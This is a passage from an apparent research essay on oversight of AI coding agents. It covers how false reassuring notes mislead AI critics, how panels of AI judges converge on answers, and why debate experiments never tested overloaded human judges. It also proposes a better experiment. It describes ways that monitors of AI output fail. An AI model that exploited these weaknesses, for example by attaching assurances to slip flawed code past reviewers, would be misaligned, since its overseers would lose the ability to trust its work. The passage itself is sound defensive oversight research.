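The asymmetry looks Spinozan, but it could arise without the models believing every note they read, because a warning gives a reader something to look for, while an assurance suggests that there is nothing left to do. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, so an analysis tool's reassurance offered little benefit to weigh against the risk.

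Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven worked at first but failed on new functions. It worked better to have the model first check each note separately against the code, then judge the function while seeing which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy with false assurances by 12 points for one model (p = .002) and by about half as much for another, though the second gain was not reliable. A company that uses an AI critic should therefore probably not let it read the coding agent's note before it reads the code. If the critic needs the note, it can check each claim separately.

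Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily help, because they may follow one another. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate they had read. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often (27.8%) than a right one (11.1%). The mixed panels also gave each judge a different invented background, so the difference may not be due only to the mix of models.

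### No test of an overloaded judge

None of these debate or critique experiments varied the human judge's load. None gave some judges a second task, compared short deadlines with long ones or measured whether people judged the fortieth debate as well as the first. Researchers instead tried to keep load down. Khan and colleagues limited a whole debate to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to keep people's attention. The results therefore describe judges who had enough time and usually only one task.

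The three explanations of acceptance predict different failures in an overloaded judge. On the Spinozan model, she accepts each side's argument as she reads it and lacks the attention to reject either, so she may side with whichever she read last. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time partly because earlier work found that judges can favour the second speaker. On the guessing account, she would side with the system that has the better record, or pick at random if she knows of no difference. On the effort account, she would stop as soon as one side sounded good enough, like the judges who ended a debate after one round.

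In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that a weaker judge became less accurate after two rounds of debate, and that the judges favoured longer arguments regardless of quality. The judges also did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. AI models do not tire as people do, so these results only hint that length is a problem for human overseers, but they support putting evidence beside a claim rather than adding more prose about it.

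Time is the more certain problem. Human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues averaged more than nine minutes per judgement, and those in the COVID-19 experiment averaged about 11. At 11 minutes each, the developer could judge about 43 claims in an eight-hour day, not 300. Even a debate that exposed every error would save her only 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes per patch. The company loses 1,000 minutes to each error, so raising her catch rate from 60% to 80% would save it 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 minutes per patch. A full debate could save that much on changes to the login code, but is unlikely to on a typo fix.

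A useful experiment would give every reviewer the same amount of time rather than the same number of claims. Some would see only the coding agent's claim, some would also see one critique, and some would read a debate. Half of each group would have a queue too long to finish. The agent should be right about nine times in ten, and the critic should sometimes be wrong too, so that researchers could count how often reviewers accept false claims and false objections. If a debate helps reviewers who have time to spare but a single critique helps those who don't, averaging their results would hide the finding most relevant to someone with 300 outputs to review.
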